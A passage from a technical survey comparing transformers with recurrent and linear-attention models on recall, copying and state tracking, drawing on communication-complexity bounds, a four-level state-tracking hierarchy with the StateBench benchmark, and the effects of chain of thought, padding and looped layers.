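In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) apply the same argument to copying and bound how often the model must fail. Once the model has read the string, its state determines the whole copy, so a model with M possible states can produce at most M different copies. A vocabulary of D tokens gives D^L strings of length L, so the model fails on a uniformly random string with probability at least 1 − M/D^L. If the state is one bit too small to distinguish all the strings, the model fails at least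 half the time.

The bound applies only if the model has to keep all that information. When the index comes before the list, a recurrent model can count positions as it reads and store a single bit. Jelassi and colleagues tested both orders on a similar task, in which the model finds a short key in a string and outputs the tokens after it. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, Mamba and an LSTM did poorly on longer strings when the key came last, but generalized perfectly when it came first.

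Merrill and colleagues list how much each kind of layer stores in the Olmo 3 configuration with a context of 32,000 tokens:

| Layer | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 268.4 million |
| Grouped-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 67.1 million |
| Grouped-query attention over the last 4,096 tokens only | 8.39 million |
| Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid | 0.55 million |

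At 16 bits per number, the GDN layer's state holds 8.8 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so one layer could in principle store about 590,000 arbitrary tokens. Storage capacity alone therefore does not rule out perfect recall over a context of 32,000 tokens, even for a single GDN layer.

### How attention finds an item

A transformer keeps the whole list, so it only has to find the right position. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) construct a one-layer transformer that does this with a width proportional to log N for lists of length N. This width is enough because the keys for different positions only need to be nearly perpendicular. On the order of log N dimensions can hold N vectors with a dot product of at most 1/4 between any two and at least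 3/4 between each vector and itself, whereas N exactly perpendicular keys would need N dimensions.

The query is the vector for the requested position, multiplied by a factor η. The right position then has a score of at least 3η/4 and every other position at most η/4, so the right one receives a share of the attention of at least

1 / (1 + N·exp(−η/2)).

With 1,000 positions and η = 20, this is more than 95%, and the feed-forward network can remove the rest as noise. The factor η only has to grow in proportion to log N.

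Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that can copy its input. To choose the next token, the model looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens it has written and outputs the token that followed them there. This fails only if the input contains the same run of tokens twice. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance of a repeated run is below 9% for runs of five letters and below 0.4% for runs of six. Trained transformers seem to use this method. When the researchers planted repeated runs in the input, accuracy held up for runs of up to four tokens but fell for runs of five or more.

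Attention satisfies the counting bound because its stored keys and values grow with the context. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a transformer's memory use on copying is close to the minimum any model would need.

### Alice, Bob and the hidden state

Bhattamishra and colleagues extend the lower bound to other tasks using communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. Suppose Alice holds the first part of an input and Bob holds the rest. If an RNN solves the task, Alice can run it on her part and send Bob the hidden state, and Bob can finish the run. If the state has m numbers of p bits each, Alice sends only mp bits. For index lookup, Alice holds the list and Bob holds the index. Earlier work had shown that Alice must send about N bits in this case, so m must be at least about N/p.

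To test whether the two halves of a string are equal, an RNN also needs a state whose size is proportional to the string's length. If two different first halves led to the same state, the RNN would accept both when the same second half followed. A two-layer transformer of logarithmic width can do the test. In the first layer, each position in the second half attends to its counterpart in the first half and compares the two symbols. The second layer averages over all positions to detect any mismatch.

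In the nearest-neighbor task, the model reads a series of labeled vectors and must give a new vector the label of the most similar earlier one. When the new vectors exactly repeat earlier ones, this becomes associative recall, in which a model must return the value that came with a given key. An RNN that can do this could also decide whether two lists of N bits, one held by Alice and the other by Bob, ever have a 1 in the same place. Alice gives the RNN her bits as labels and sends its state to Bob, who asks for the label at each place where his list has a 1. That problem is known to need communication proportional to N, so the size of the RNN's state must also be proportional to N. A two-layer transformer of logarithmic width can find the nearest vector in its first layer and fetch the label in its second, provided the nearest vector is closer than the others by a sufficient margin.

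The same tool also gives a result in favour of RNNs. The task is to check that all the brackets match in a string with two kinds of brackets, nested at most two deep, such as ([])(). An RNN of constant size can do this, because it only has to remember the open brackets, of which there are never more than two. A one-layer transformer needs a size roughly proportional to the length of the string. Its attention output is a weighted average, so however the positions are divided between Alice and Bob, each can add up their own share and exchange the totals. Suppose Alice gets the odd positions and Bob the even ones. In a string like [](), her opening brackets must match his closing ones pair by pair, and checking this is as hard as testing two strings for equality. The limit does not apply to transformers with two layers. In experiments, a one-layer transformer of width 256 did well up to length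 100 and struggled on longer strings, while a two-layer transformer and an LSTM, both of width 64, were nearly perfect up to length 400.

### Composing two functions

Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Deep Learning*, prove a similar-looking bound that has a different cause. Their task is function composition, such as finding the birthday of Chopin's father from a list of fathers and a list of birthdays. The model reads x, then a table of a function g with n entries, then a table of f, and must compute f(g(x)). A single linear layer with a state of d numbers at p bits each is wrong with probability at least 1/6 on a random f if (d² + d)p is less than half of n log n.

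In the proof, Grace knows g and Faye knows f. Grace runs the layer on her table and sends the resulting state to Xavier, who must find the answer. Faye does not have that state, but she can merge her linear updates into one matrix and one vector, as the parallel scan does, and send Xavier those d² + d numbers. Since she does not know which entry of f he needs, she has to send about n log n bits.

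Linearity is the obstacle to computing f(g(x)). A nonlinear RNN needs only a few times log n bits of memory, because it can store x until it reaches g(x), then store g(x) until it reaches f(g(x)). Three linear layers can also do this if each passes its value to the next, although Zubić and colleagues conjecture that no fixed number of layers is enough for repeated composition. If the table of f comes before the table of g, the counting argument applies, and every recurrent model has to store the whole table of f.

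### Copying experiments and their tuning

To see whether trained models differ in the same way, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. When trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba failed on strings only slightly longer, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

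Pretrained models showed a similar gap. When the researchers gave them a phone book with 70 or more entries and asked for one person's number, a Pythia transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models generally predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. When the models had to copy a text, shuffling its words first hurt Mamba more than the transformers. This is consistent with a limited memory, since shuffled text is harder to compress, but the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to store the text.

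Part of the gap came from how the models were tuned. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) carried out more than 3,000 training runs and found that Mamba learns recall and copying only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier comparisons could easily miss. The model's shape also mattered. On the copying task, a 24-layer Mamba with 150 million weights was right 16% of the time, while a wider 12-layer Mamba with the same number of weights was right every time. A Mamba layer's state grows in proportion to its width, so the successful model had the smaller total state, and a lack of capacity cannot explain why the deeper one failed.

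### How much of the loss gap is recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how much recall matters in ordinary text by comparing transformers with gated convolutions, an earlier family of efficient models that mix tokens mostly through fixed filters. They counted a token as a recall hit if it completed a token pair that had appeared earlier in the context but was rare in the training data, such as the second "Rice" in a text about Tim Rice. Recall hits were 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between the two kinds of model. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

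The 82% figure applies to models from 2023, and newer recurrent models have a much smaller gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained a transformer and four linear RNNs, each with about 340 million weights, on the same text. By the same kind of definition, 1.7% of tokens were recall hits. The linear models' loss on these tokens was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than the transformer's, while on other tokens the difference ranged from −0.02 to +0.04. When these differences are weighted by the number of tokens, recall hits explain less than a tenth of DeltaNet's total gap and roughly a fifth of GDN's. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) had no total gap because its advantage on other tokens outweighed its disadvantage on recall hits.

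The remaining weakness is mostly in exact matching over long distances. When a rare word reappeared at least 512 tokens after its first mention, the linear models' extra loss was 0.52 to 0.85 if the token before it was the same as at the first mention, but only 0.02 to 0.20 if that token was different. A question-answering test showed the same pattern. The researchers replaced the answer in each document with another, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. When asked the original question, the transformer gave the new answer in 16.4% of cases and KDA in 14.4%. When given the four words that preceded the answer in the document, they gave it in 73.8% and 60.3% of cases.

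*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced retrieval to a few attention heads or their recurrent equivalents. On multiple-choice questions, one head condenses each answer option into its last token, and a later head picks out the right option. In a cut-down Llama model that scored 66% on the MMLU test, switching off either head reduced the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Mamba models develop the same two-step mechanism, but they need more heads for it, and those heads spread weight over neighboring tokens. The cut-down Llama kept 98% of its score with one head of the second kind, while a Mamba model needed four to keep 86%.

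### Capacity that training leaves unused

The counting bound would explain these failures only if the states were full. To find out how much a state holds in practice, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models on lists of random key–value pairs. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, and changing the number of weights by a factor of 16 made little difference. This recall is far below the theoretical limit, since 32 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 512 bits and each pair carried at most 24.

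Even at that rate, a single DeltaNet layer with the state size used in their language models recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens. At the slightly lower rate they measured for a larger vocabulary, the GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid would hold about 15,000 pairs.

Ordinary training did not bring out this ability. The researchers gave pretrained models a passage followed by a repetition of it and measured how often they correctly predicted the next token of the repetition. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did no better than if it had not seen the passage before. After further training on copying alone, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% at that length, but its accuracy on new text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

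Lindqvist and Orvieto got better results with a milder treatment. For the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within each text and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. All four linear models then matched a normally trained transformer on distant recall hits, but their perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 2 points. At this scale, then, poor recall comes mainly from what the models learn and secondarily from the size of their state.

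### Larger and growing states

A larger state helps at longer contexts. In *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026), GDN predicts text better than a transformer early in the context but falls behind at around 10,000 tokens, while a version with an eightfold larger state is still ahead at 64,000. In *StateX* (2025), Shen, Chen and colleagues enlarge the state only after pretraining, which avoids most of the extra training compute, and they report better recall.

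In GDN, every token updates the whole state, so a larger state takes more computation. Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Delta Memory*, replace the state with a large table in which each head updates only 64 rows and reads 64 rows per token. This makes the state about 4,000 times larger for the same number of arithmetic operations, though a training step takes 16% longer. They trained models with 8 billion weights in which every fourth layer used GDN, the new layer or full attention, and the rest used attention over the last 128 tokens. The table gives accuracy on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 131,000 tokens:

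| | GDN | Sparse Delta Memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 tasks | 34.3 | 50.3 | 61.3 |
| Finding one long random identifier | 32.6 | 74.9 | 70.1 |
| Finding one of many similar entries | 1.0 | 4.7 | 58.0 |

Cabannes and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure in the last row. Making the keys as distinct as possible raised accuracy about tenfold at the same state size, so different keys must often have landed on the same rows. Larger states still did better when the keys were held fixed, and they attribute this part of the failure to the limits of a bounded state. The counting limit itself cannot be the cause, because even at 20 bits per token, 131,000 tokens carry 2.6 million bits, and the GDN model's combined state has about 35 million.

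Other designs let the memory grow with the text. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) keeps a number of states that grows with the logarithm of the length, and *Key-Value Means* (2026) lets the designer choose a growth rate, such as the square root of the length. Both delay when the memory runs out, but any memory that grows more slowly than the text will eventually be too small to hold an arbitrary list. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) uses communication arguments to prove lower bounds of this kind for linear and log-linear attention. *Memory Caching* (2026) saves copies of earlier states and narrows the gap with transformers on recall tasks, though transformers remain the most accurate.

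## Four levels of state tracking and where each architecture falls

Recall requires a large memory whose contents never change. The S5 problem requires only enough memory to store one of 120 arrangements, but every token can change the arrangement. Much of what a reader has to follow in a program or a story lies between these extremes. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary a knife just before a murder. A reader needs only the latest handover to know who has the knife.

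*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts state-tracking problems into four levels by the kind of update they allow. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | Line of code | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | let x = 4 | sets a variable once and for all |
| Aperiodic | x = 2 | overwrites a variable with a fixed value |
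| Solvable | x = x + 5 | changes a variable by a fixed amount |
| General | (x, y) = (y, x) | swaps two variables |

At the first level, x receives only one value, so that is its final value. At the second, its final value is the most recent one it received. At the third, a reader has to find the last plain assignment to x and add every increment since then. The total wraps around at some maximum, which keeps the number of states finite. At the fourth, the value in x may have passed through many other variables, and the reader has to trace its path.

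A program with a spare variable can swap x and y without a swap instruction, using the three copies tmp = x, x = y and y = tmp. Swaps among four or fewer variables generate only solvable groups, so a program made of swaps needs at least five variables to go beyond the solvable level.

### Chains of simple machines

The formal definitions concern the monoid of a problem, which contains every combined effect that a list of updates can have:

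- A monoid is r-trivial if no change can ever be undone. If further updates can turn x into y, and others can turn y back into x, then x and y must be the same element.
- It is aperiodic if repeating any element eventually stops having an effect, so that xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ for some n. Setting a variable to 2 meets this condition after one use, while flipping a light switch never does.
- It is solvable if every group inside it is solvable.

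The levels come from Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that a chain of simple parts can simulate any machine with finitely many states. Each part reads the current token and the states of the parts before it. For example, two light switches can count from 0 to 3 and start again. The first switch flips at every token, and the second flips only if the first was on. With the second switch written first, the states are 00, 01, 10, 11 and then 00 again.

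One kind of part is the flip-flop, which holds a value until a token overwrites it. A simpler version, the latch, can be set only once. The other parts are simple groups, which no chain of smaller parts can simulate. These are either counters modulo a prime or noncommutative groups, the smallest of which consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects. Latches alone produce the r-trivial level, and flip-flops produce the aperiodic level. Chains of flip-flops and prime counters produce the solvable level, and any problem that needs a noncommutative simple group belongs to the general level. The decomposition resembles factoring a number into primes, except that the same machine can have several decompositions.

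A stack of layers can simulate such a chain. If one block of layers can act as the first part and another as the second, the feed-forward network between them can look up the second part's next update from the token and the first part's state. An architecture therefore covers a level if its layers can implement each kind of part that the level needs.

### How precision moves the transformer

One attention head can implement a latch by checking whether the token that sets the latch has appeared anywhere in the context. Softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits can do little more. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* brings together earlier proofs that they solve exactly the r-trivial problems. This result depends on how the hardware adds numbers, because the same transformers can also solve some aperiodic problems with ordinary left-to-right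 floating-point addition.

Mixed precision allows more bits inside the attention sum and a fixed number everywhere else. This raises softmax transformers above the r-trivial level, but they still can't solve every aperiodic problem. They therefore can't build a flip-flop that works at all lengths, since a stack of flip-flops could solve every aperiodic problem. In a single head, attention scores have a bounded range, so the latest write can outweigh each earlier write only by a bounded factor, and enough earlier writes will together outweigh it. Theorists think the problems solvable at mixed precision are the same ones on which transformers can generalize to longer inputs.

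With log precision, attention can tell all positions apart. The strongest result here is for averaging hard attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the highest-scoring positions. One such layer is enough to track a flip-flop, because a small bonus that grows with position gives the latest write the highest score.

A counter modulo a prime p takes eight layers. The first step counts how often each value has occurred, and the next layers find the remainder of each count after division by p. If p is 3 and the updates are +1, +2, +2 and +1, each value has occurred twice, so the total is 1·2 + 2·2 = 6, which leaves remainder 0. Tracking the arrangement of three cups needs two counters, so it takes 16 layers by this construction.

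Transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision can therefore solve every problem at the solvable level. They stay inside TC0, so they cannot solve any problem beyond that level if TC0 and NC1 differ. Liu and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for transformers that may vary with input length. Softmax transformers at log precision also stay inside TC0, but nobody knows whether they can solve every problem at the solvable level.

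### Where the recurrent models fall

A single DeltaNet layer can act as a flip-flop by setting β to 1 for tokens that write and to 0 for all others. GDN therefore covers the whole aperiodic level with a fixed number of bits, even if its eigenvalues are all nonnegative. With negative eigenvalues as well, it covers all four levels, although the proof places a fixed string of tokens before the input. Adding attention to such a model cannot let it track more kinds of finite state.

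Sarrof and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem in the same way for diagonal models. Mamba can recognize the star-free languages, which are exactly the regular languages with an aperiodic monoid, so it belongs at the second level. They also show that a diagonal model could recognize every regular language known to be in TC0 if the entries of its transition matrix depended on the token and could be negative or complex. Those languages make up the solvable level.

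| Architecture | Bits per number | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | fixed | r-trivial; some aperiodic ones with certain ways of adding |
| Softmax transformer | mixed | all r-trivial and some aperiodic ones |
| Softmax transformer | log | none beyond solvable*; exact level unknown |
| Averaging-hard-attention transformer | log | exactly the solvable ones* |
| Mamba | fixed after the binary point | exactly the aperiodic ones |
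| GDN, nonnegative eigenvalues | fixed, with rounding | all aperiodic and some others; exact level unknown |
| GDN, negative eigenvalues allowed | fixed | all four levels |

\* if TC0 and NC1 differ

At fixed precision, then, the softmax transformer is far weaker than its TC0 bound suggests. GDN has an advantage over it that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture and that begins at the second level, with ordinary overwriting.

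### How rounding can replace a negative eigenvalue

Grazzi and colleagues' proof that parity needs a negative or complex eigenvalue assumes exact multiplication. The construction in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* avoids needing such an eigenvalue by rounding.

The layer stores every number as a multiple of 1/25 and rounds each product to the nearest such multiple before adding. At every token it applies I − kkᵀ with k = (−3/5, 4/5), which gives

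A = (1/25) · [[16, 12], [12, 9]].

Suppose the state is (9, 8), in units of 1/25. The products for the first entry are 5.76 and 3.84, which round to 6 and 4 and add up to 10. Those for the second are 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 4 and 3 and add up to 7, so the new state is (10, 7). At the next token, the same calculation gives 6 + 3 = 9 and 5 + 3 = 8, which returns the state to (9, 8). The entries differ by 1 in (9, 8) and by 3 in (10, 7), so the output stage can use the difference to determine whether the number of tokens is even.

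In exact arithmetic, the first token would move the state to (9.6, 7.2) and all later tokens would leave it there, because A only erases the component along k. That point is not on the grid, so the rounded state alternates between two nearby grid points. The construction also works with rounding to two decimal places. It extends to parity on strings of zeros and ones, since setting β to 0 for each zero leaves the state unchanged.

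However, this mechanism depends on applying the matrices one at a time. A parallel scan would first multiply A by A. Even with the same rounding, that product is A, so two tokens would have the same effect as one and the alternation would disappear. Training code processes GDN in chunks, so trained models are unlikely to learn this mechanism.

Other number formats can add power more directly. For example, if integers wrapped around to 0 after the largest value, simple addition would count modulo a fixed number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* instead assumes that a value stays in an error state once it overflows.

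Some linear RNNs outside the GDN family can track a periodic pattern without rounding. Suppose the token a applies [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and the token b applies [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]. Each matrix has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but applying the pair ab six times returns every state to its starting value. The model can therefore tell whether ab has occurred an even number of times in a string such as ababab. The impossibility proof for parity does not cover this case because the proof uses strings that repeat a single token. GDN cannot use these two matrices because its transition matrices are always symmetric.

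The exact level of GDN with nonnegative eigenvalues is still unknown. One missing piece is a way to take remainders. Softmax attention at log precision can sum the increments, and GDN can build the flip-flops, so a hybrid of the two would cover the solvable level if some component could reduce the sum modulo p. It is unknown whether GDN could do this itself with more bits.

### A benchmark with matched levels

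Ai2 released StateBench in November 2026 to compare models on all four levels. Each problem gives the starting values of 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, then lists up to 64,000 assignments. The model either picks the final state from five options, where random guessing would score 20%, or writes it out.

The researchers first generate a program that mixes swaps with overwriting by new values. For the solvable version, they replace each copy between variables with an equivalent increment. For the aperiodic version, they write in the copied value instead, and for the r-trivial version, they make every assignment repeat the variable's initial value. The four versions therefore have the same number of variables and assignments, in the same positions. A drawback is that programs with two or four variables have too few variables to belong to the general level.

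Each problem comes in six formats. One is plain code, and another gives spreadsheet instructions such as "Enter 8 in cell A1." Three others describe painted cubes, people moving between rooms, and colored status lights. The last, taken from the RULER benchmark, hides "magic numbers" in unrelated text.

### Models trained on the benchmark

In the first experiments, the researchers trained models with 275 million weights from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. Two of the models were transformers, one with rotary position encodings and one with none. The others were GDN and a hybrid of GDN and attention, each with and without negative eigenvalues.

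Both transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic problems at the training lengths. Accuracy began to fall just beyond those lengths without position encodings, but held up to about ten times the training length with rotary encodings. Neither transformer fully learned the general problems, even at the training lengths. Both GDN models generalized perfectly on the first three levels, and both hybrids generalized almost perfectly.

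On the general level, GDN learned the task at the training lengths with either range of eigenvalues. The version with negative eigenvalues generalized to about ten times those lengths, while the other failed just beyond them. This matches the theory's predicted order, but a model that had learned the exact solution would have kept working up to length 64,000. One likely reason is that GDN's swaps are slightly imperfect and the errors add up over many steps.

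The transformers did worse than their expressive power allows, since even a fixed-precision softmax transformer can express a solution to every r-trivial problem. GDN with nonnegative eigenvalues did better than expected, given that solvable problems seem to require counting modulo some number. The rounding construction shows that a solution can exist for some of these problems, but nobody has shown that the trained model uses a similar solution.

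The way the problems were built may allow a shortcut. If each increment takes a variable from its old value to the value it would have copied, a model can sometimes infer both values from the size of the increment. Suppose the variables hold 10, 11 and 37, and one of them increases by 26. Only 11 and 37 differ by 26, so the new value must be 37, whatever happened to that variable before. A model that learned this rule would need recall and a little arithmetic but no modular counter. It is not known whether any of the models learned it, so their success on the solvable problems is weak evidence about the power of nonnegative eigenvalues.

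To find out whether real programs need the harder levels, the researchers measured the share of a program's steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median share was about 8% for r-trivial and aperiodic problems and about 75% for the other two levels. Within the general level, models did worse on problems with a higher share. The distribution for Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, had peaks at very low and very high shares. The peak at high shares suggests that much ordinary code needs more than overwriting. However, a high share doesn't distinguish increments from swaps, and a running total with no upper limit would also have a high share without fitting any of the four levels.

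### Pretrained models

The second set of experiments used language models with no special training on StateBench. Two of them, the transformer Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart Olmo Hybrid, had 7 billion weights each. The researchers also pretrained a transformer, a GDN model and a hybrid with 275 million weights each, and a hybrid with 2.7 billion. All the recurrent layers allowed negative eigenvalues. The training texts were at most 8,000 tokens long until a final phase, which used texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The test problems were up to 128,000 tokens long.

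Every model did well on r-trivial problems except the small transformer, which fell to chance on inputs longer than 8,000 tokens. On aperiodic problems, the two larger Olmo models reached only about 90%, and accuracy dropped further as the inputs grew. The small GDN model still scored about 50% beyond 64,000 tokens. On general problems, every model scored at chance at all input lengths.

A lack of expressive power cannot explain this last result. The shortest problems contain so few swaps that a deep transformer could merge them in a few layers, and the GDN layers can in principle track swaps of any number of variables. Apparently, neither kind of model learned to track the swaps during pretraining.

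*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests that pretrained models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state of the described world step by step across tokens or layers. This method can find the first or latest assignment to a variable, which is enough for the two easiest levels. To trace a value through a long series of swaps, a model would have to work out which variable to look up next after each retrieval.

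Small models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems in the RULER format, but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. A score on one format therefore can't measure an architecture's ability to track state. The scores above are each model's best across the six formats, so they are optimistic estimates.

### Frontier models

The researchers also tested four proprietary models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four had to write out the final state, and all did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On solvable and general problems, accuracy declined as inputs grew longer, reaching chance (near zero in this setting) at between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

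Length alone does not explain the decline, because the easier problems contained just as many assignments. The theorems do not imply failure at these lengths either. At the benchmark's typical 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, 64,000 tokens contain a few thousand updates, which a transformer could in principle merge in about a dozen layers.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes the four as reasoning models but gives no limit or setting for how much reasoning they could write before answering. The result is therefore hard to compare with the theorems, which concern a single pass through the network. A model that answered immediately would have to compute thousands of updates inside its layers, while one that wrote down the state after every few updates would need little depth but would have to copy thousands of intermediate results without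 a mistake.

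## How extra computation steps change the comparison

The bound on transformers covers a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. But a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each token becomes input to the next pass. If the model writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate results before its answer, the number of passes can grow with the size of the problem. Blank tokens and repeated layers also give a transformer more computation. How much each method helps depends largely on whether it adds steps in sequence or only more work in parallel.

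### Writing down the state

A model with a chain of thought can track the five cups by writing down the new row after every swap, for example CBADE, then CBEDA, then BCEDA. Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so no pass has to apply more than one swap, however long the list of swaps is.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a fixed transformer can simulate any finite-state machine on an input of n tokens by writing n + 1 tokens. The newest token holds the machine's current state. At each step, attention retrieves the state update given by the next unused input token, and the feed-forward network looks up the resulting state, which becomes the next written token.

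Finding the right update is the hard part. Attention takes averages, so it can only produce a count divided by the position. A count of 3 becomes 3/7 at position 7 and 3/12 at position 12. The proof pairs each fraction with 1 divided by the position, which gives the vectors (3/7, 1/7) and (3/12, 1/12). These point in the same direction, so scaling them to length 1 makes them identical, and attention can then match equal counts at different positions. The construction needs averaging hard attention and a slightly more flexible normalization step than standard transformers have.

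The same technique lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved, and attention recovers the content of a cell by finding the machine's last visit to it. Transformers with polynomially many written tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P. In a single pass at log precision, none of the architectures compared so far can solve problems outside L. With no limit on the number of written tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain.

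Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a very short chain adds little, because a transformer stays in TC0 if the number of tokens it writes is only proportional to log n. If each token is one bit, c·log₂ n tokens allow only n^c different chains, so a polynomial-size circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. They also prove that a transformer can evaluate any Boolean circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, one per gate, even if it uses a fixed number of bits to store each number. Their construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, so it needs a different network for each input length.

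Li and colleagues also trained transformers on the S5 problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers. Models that wrote out the partial products solved the task. A chain of thought also gives the model more labels to learn from, so one set of models without a chain was trained to predict the same partial products at the input positions. These models still mostly did no better than guessing, which suggests that the extra steps matter, not just the extra labels.

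Tracking n updates this way takes about n sequential passes through the whole network. During training, the model can still process all the steps in parallel because the text already contains them, but at inference it has to work through the updates one at a time, like a classical RNN.

### Why a recurrent model gains less

A chain of thought does not make up for a recurrent model's limited memory. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that an RNN whose memory grows more slowly than its input fails at index lookup on long lists, however long its chain of thought. Everything the RNN generates after reading the list depends only on its state at that point and the question. If two lists produce the same state, the RNN generates the same chain and answer for both. A transformer can attend to the original list at every token it generates.

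The limit also affects tasks that do not look like recall. One is deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. Suppose a graph has two hubs, and every other node has an edge to one of them. Each node's choice of hub stores one bit. Adding an edge between two nodes that are adjacent in the list of nodes makes the graph a tree if they connect to different hubs, and creates a cycle if they connect to the same one. An RNN that reads this edge last must already have stored which hub each node connects to. A transformer of constant size can solve the problem by walking through the graph and writing down its path, which takes a number of tokens proportional to the number of nodes.

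Wen and colleagues trained small Mamba models and transformers on a task using graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Neither solved the task without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. When the models could also write search queries that fetched edges from the input, all of them solved the task almost perfectly. In theory, an RNN with a chain of thought can solve every problem in P if it can search its context this way, or if it has a single attention layer at the end.

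There is no matching gap in the other direction, because a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate a constant-size RNN that also uses one. It does so by evaluating the circuit for each recurrent update gate by gate, although it may have to write many more tokens. Written steps therefore remove the transformer's weakness at state tracking, but the RNN remains weak at recall once the input is too large for its state.

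### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Another way to add computation is padding, which appends blank tokens to the input. The model processes them in the same pass as the input, so they add workspace but no sequential steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. Padding thus closes any gap between ordinary transformers and TC0, but padded transformers still cannot solve the S5 problem if TC0 and NC1 differ. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that attention type and model width hardly affect this result, but precision does. With a constant number of bits, padded transformers reach only AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates and does not contain parity.

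Repeating layers adds sequential steps. In the merging tree of Liu and colleagues, each layer doubles the number of updates a position has combined. Every round does the same job, so a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times, can use one block for all the rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that for any regular language, a single looped network can recognize it at every input length n by running its block about log₂ n times. The block has eight layers, and nine more layers follow the loop. Much of the block's computation determines which positions should merge in the current round, because this can't be built into layers that are reused in every round.

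With separate weights for each round, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. This gives a more cautious estimate for existing transformers than the tree construction of Liu and colleagues, which needs fewer layers but relies on special position encodings and omits residual connections. By the new bound, 32 layers are enough for 64 updates and 80 layers for about 262,000, though a better construction might need fewer.

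To see what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 even permutations of five objects. They recorded the longest sequence on which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length required about 4.8 more layers. With the depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations. According to the fitted lines, a model with 24 layers of width 512 handles about 310 permutations, and a six-layer model would need a width of around 2^49 to match it. That width is extrapolated from models no wider than 1,024, but it shows that width is a poor substitute for depth on this task.

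Combining loops and padding lets transformers solve more problems. With polynomially many blank tokens and about log n loops, they solve exactly the problems in TC1, the class solvable by circuits with majority gates and depth proportional to log n. These include deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, even without the sorted order that the nonlinear RNN needed. The construction assigns a blank token to every triple of nodes i, k and j. In each loop, that token checks whether short enough paths lead from i to k and from k to j. If they do, the model records a path from i to j, which may be twice as long. A graph with 128 nodes needs over two million blank tokens, so the construction proves what is possible but isn't practical. TC1 circuits built from two-input gates can have depth proportional to (log n)², the same as the bound for nonlinear RNNs at log precision.

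The table compares these additions for a transformer at log precision. The positive results assume averaging hard attention.

| Addition | What the transformer can solve | Extra steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many blank tokens | exactly TC0 | none |
| About log n written tokens | nothing outside TC0 | log n |
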